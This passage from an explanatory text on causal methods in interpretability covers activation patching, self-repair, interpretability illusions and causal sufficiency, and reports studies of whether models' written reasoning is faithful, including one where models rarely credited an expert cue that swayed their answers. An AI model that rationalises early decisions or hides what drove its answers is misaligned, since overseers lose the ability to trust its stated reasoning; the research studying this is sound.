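5. Compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from an undisturbed run on the second prompt.

Both methods are hard interventions on the component, since the prompt no longer affects its output. Steering is a soft intervention. It adds a multiple of a vector v to an activation h,

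h ← h + αv

and the new activation still depends on everything that shaped the old one. Researchers usually obtain v by training or by contrasting prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead used the vector that a single neuron adds to the residual stream, which steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did.

Unlike drug trials and casino inspections, experiments on activations let a researcher run the same prompt with and without the change, using the same random draws, and see both results for a single case. Opposite effects in different cases then show up individually instead of cancelling out in an average. The researcher can also hold later components at their recorded values to block some routes from a component to the answer while leaving others open.

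### When another path carries the same information

Suppose x = 1 if a prompt contains a certain name, and Y = 1 if the model repeats it. Head A detects the name. Head B is a backup that becomes active only if the name is present and A is silent:

A = x

B = 1 if x = 1 and A = 0, otherwise B = 0

Y = A + B

| Prompt | Intervention | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name present | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
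| Name present | A patched to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Name present | A patched to 0, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name absent | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name absent | A patched to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the undisturbed run, A produces all of Y. When a researcher patches in the value of A from the prompt without the name, B produces Y instead, and the model still repeats the name. The patch cut A off from the original prompt, as intended. The researcher can conclude that replacing A alone does not change the answer to this prompt, but not that A had no part in producing that answer in the undisturbed run.

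If her description leaves out B, she could easily conclude that the prompt affects A and Y separately. A and Y always agree across ordinary prompts, yet setting A to 0 when the name is present does not change Y. This happens because setting A to 0 lowers Y by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through B. She can expose the direct effect by holding B at 0, or by patching in the opposite direction, from the prompt with the name to the one without it.

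### Compensation in language models

Real models also compensate for missing components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might therefore encourage backups.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a task in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. Three heads normally copy the name to the output. After all three were ablated, two other heads that normally lower the name's score lowered it less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Like B in the example, some other heads normally did little but began to support the name after the ablation.

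Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for individual heads. A head's direct effect is the amount by which its output raises the score of the correct next token, not counting its influence on other components. They define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated the heads of the model Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head made the correct token more likely.

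Part of this effect involves no backup component. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream. The new scale S′ is then smaller, and dividing by it enlarges every other component's contribution:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

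With an original score of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is

0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

The rescaling has offset 0.19 of the loss, although every other head and neuron did what it did before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of self-repair comes from this scale. A description in terms of heads leaves out the scale, which depends on all the heads and multiplies all their contributions. The scale is therefore a common cause that can make those contributions rise and fall together.

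### Values that the model never produces

The choice of replacement value also affects the result. Rushing and Nanda examined one head of a smaller model on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a value from unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. They also set to zero another head, in the last attention layer of a model where only the rescaling could have compensated. This sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting it.

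A head may never output exactly zero on real text, so setting its output to zero can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Their response may then be a poor guide to what the head normally does. Using the head's output from unrelated text instead ensures that the head can produce the value, but it can still create a combination that never occurs naturally, such as A = 0 when the name is present. Steering can push activations even further from those that occur on real text, as it did in the experiments by Heidari and colleagues.

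A patch can also work through a route that is normally inactive. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) credits this finding to Makelov and colleagues, who call it an interpretability illusion. For example, suppose a model has two neurons, p and q. Neuron p is 1 when the prompt contains the name and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the model depends on it. Neuron q is always 0, but if it were active, it would raise the name's score by the same amount.

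The researcher studies the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two neurons. Their state (p, q) is (1, 0) with the name and (0, 0) without it, so the activation along v is 1/√2 in the first case and 0 in the second. She runs the prompt without the name and patches in the value along v from the other prompt. The new state is

(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0.5, 0.5)

Since q is now 0.5, the score rises by 0.5. The activation along v tracks the name, and changing it changes the score, so the researcher may conclude that the model uses this direction to recognise the name. But the activation tracks the name only because of p, which has no effect on the score. The score changes because the patch is a compound treatment that also changes q, which otherwise never varies. If she patches either neuron separately between the two prompts, the score stays the same.

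### Features defined by neurons

Researchers often test whether a simple model made of features is a causal abstraction of a network, meaning that setting a feature in the simple model gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. A feature is usually a weighted combination of neurons, so many neuron settings can produce the same feature value. As with total cholesterol, the effect of that value is well defined only if all these settings affect the outcome in the same way.

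Researchers must also decide whether a causal model should include a feature together with the neurons that define it. Hoffmann-Kolss argues that causal sufficiency gives the wrong answer to questions of this kind. In her example, the common cause of a barometer reading and a storm could be the change in air pressure between two times, or it could be the two pressures themselves. All three variables are direct common causes, so a causally sufficient model must contain all three. But the change cannot be 35 hectopascals if the two pressures are 1015 and 990, because they differ by 25. Such combinations have probability zero, so the probability of a storm given one of them is undefined.

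Causal models therefore usually have to satisfy a condition that rules out such sets. In Hoffmann-Kolss's version, independent fixability+, every combination of the variables' values must be possible under the laws of nature. Causal sufficiency conflicts with this condition whenever several common causes are related by definition. One could require only the common causes that can be included without a conflict, but Hoffmann-Kolss has two further objections.

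One problem is that the definition of causal sufficiency leads to a regress. Whether a variable is a direct common cause depends on which set of variables one considers. If one considers only the set being tested, that set is trivially sufficient, because only its own members can be direct causes relative to it. If one considers a larger set, that set must itself be causally sufficient, which requires a third set, and so on. Treating "direct common cause" as an undefined term stops the regress, but the condition then presupposes more causal knowledge than Hoffmann-Kolss thinks a good causal model needs.

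She also considers causal sufficiency too weak. English bread prices and the sea level in Venice have no common cause, so a model containing only these two variables is causally sufficient. But the two are correlated, so the Markov condition still requires an arrow between them.

Hoffmann-Kolss proposes that causal models should be monotonic instead. A model is monotonic if and only if, whenever it represents one variable as a direct or indirect cause of another, it would still do so after any further variables that satisfy independent fixability+ were added. A model with an arrow from the barometer to the storm is not monotonic, because adding the change in air pressure removes the arrow. The modeller can add either the change or the two pressures, and never has to add all three. Adding the causes of the sea level, such as melting ice, likewise removes the arrow between sea level and bread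 prices. Nobody can check every possible addition, so Hoffmann-Kolss treats monotonicity as an ideal to approximate.

The conflict over air pressure also arises for features. If F is the sum of two neurons and several later components depend on it, F and both neurons may count as common causes of those components. A researcher can set the neurons to any two values, but those values then determine F. Sparse autoencoders create a related difficulty. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It usually has many more features than the activation has numbers, so many combinations of feature values are impossible, and the full list of features violates independent fixability+.

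Monotonicity allows the researcher to describe the model in terms of either neurons or features. She would then check whether an arrow from a "test" feature to refusal remains when she adds other variables, such as a feature for harmful content. However, monotonicity applies only to arrows already in the model, so it still allows her to leave out the arrow from A to Y in the backup head example.

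The bread-price objection is weaker when researchers can intervene. Subsidising bakeries would lower bread prices without affecting the sea, and Hoffmann-Kolss accepts that Woodward's theory handles the case this way. She objects that his theory relies on hypothetical interventions and requires knowledge of causes outside the model. In a neural network, researchers can carry out the interventions, and can use a patch to show that two correlated features do not affect each other. But no patch can set a feature independently of the neurons that define it, so the conflict between sufficiency and definitions remains.

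### Features shared by reasoning and direct answers

If a model decides on an answer early and then writes reasoning to match, the decision should leave traces in both the reasoning and the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They tested five open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on four sets of questions, using only cases where the two answers agreed.

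They recorded the residual stream at the position of the answer in both runs, and a single sparse autoencoder translated both recordings into features. They then removed the features that were active in both runs from the direct run and measured how much less likely its answer became:

Δp = P(answer | original activation) − P(answer | activation without the shared features)

Removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most strongly active features. Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, even when Wang and colleagues matched the size of the change. On LogiQA, the shared features accounted for 96% of the effect of removing all active features in Qwen3-8B and 90% in Qwen3-1.7B.

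The similarity between the features in the two runs poorly predicted this effect. Among cases with an above-median match, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect also varied with depth, by up to 0.3 between adjacent layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Using a larger or sparser autoencoder barely changed which cases had a large effect.

Wang and colleagues take a large Δp as evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. The shared features do contribute to the answer, but a model that rationalised an early decision could produce the same result, because the decision would be present in both runs. The experiment also can't show that the features influenced the reasoning. Wang and colleagues recorded and removed them at the answer position, which comes after the reasoning, so in the run with reasoning they may be its effects:

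question → reasoning → features → answer

A researcher looking for a common cause would have to remove the features while the model was still reading the question, then let it write its reasoning and answer. If the reasoning changed, the features influenced it. She would then repeat the removal with the original reasoning prefilled. If the answer still changed, the features also affected the answer without going through the written reasoning.

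### Controls for what an activation represents

Eftekharizadeh asks what evidence would show that a model uses a particular piece of information when it explains an answer. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. When asked to explain their choice, two of the models credited the expert in fewer than 2% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4%.

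The cue might affect the explanation directly or only through the answer:

cue → answer → explanation, with a possible arrow cue → explanation

Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and looked for signs of the direct arrow inside the models. His standard compares every intervention with a control that follows the same procedure but carries no information about which option the cue named. Only the difference counts as evidence that the model uses the cue:

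specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

The table gives his results for three common kinds of evidence:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Favourable result | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | They carried 2.42 times as much as matched random components | The ratio was 1.85 on other questions, below the required 2 |
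| Activations from the answering stage change the explanation | Patching them in shifted the model's predictions by 0.194 | Activations from a run with a different cue shifted them by 0.189 |
| A direction in the activations encodes the cue | In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it shifted the predictions towards those for a different cue | A direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61–76% of this effect |

Most of the effect of erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B remained when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels, so most of it did not depend on the direction representing the cue. The whole effect was also only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. This unspecific result could still look persuasive, because the direction recovered 95% of the variation between cues and erasing it had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar statistics.

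A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard in one test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation along the cue direction with its value for a different cue. But these replacements changed the activation about 3 times as much as those along the scrambled direction and about 12 times as much as those along the random one, which could explain their larger effect. The cue contrast was also a compound treatment, because when the expert named a different option, the expert no longer agreed with the model's answer.

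Information can also be easy to find in a model whose behaviour depends on it less. The cue shifted Llama-3.2-1B's answers by 29.7 percentage points, less than half the shift in Llama-3.2-3B, but the cue's direction was almost as accurate in the smaller model (94% against 95%). A model that fails the standard may still use the cue, either through components that the experiment did not change or in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

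Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have not learned anything. This is another reason for strict controls. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a natural baseline for a claim about what a trained model has learned.

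### How close researchers are to a complete account

A complete account of a model's mechanisms would leave out no common causes, but researchers have such accounts only for tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a set of small models trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that Hilton and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed. Under their strictest standard, a full explanation must account for a model's performance well enough that any remaining surprise is no greater than the model's selection in training can explain.

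Two of the largest research groups have moved away from this goal. According to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team turned during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's team also used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has come to favour work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gives practical reasons, including the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the concern that their written reasoning will become less informative.

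Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to represent several unrelated things. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence, and that most neurons in modern models can be understood without sparse autoencoders. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (which count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this important work but argues that it does not mean researchers are about to understand models completely, and that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with much lower earlier estimates.

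If Cammarata is right, researchers could use neurons as the variables of a causal model and avoid the problem of features defined in terms of one another. But knowing what each neuron does would not make a short list of them causally sufficient. A researcher who explained a model's refusal with a hundred neurons would still have to find out whether any neuron she left out influenced several of those hundred.
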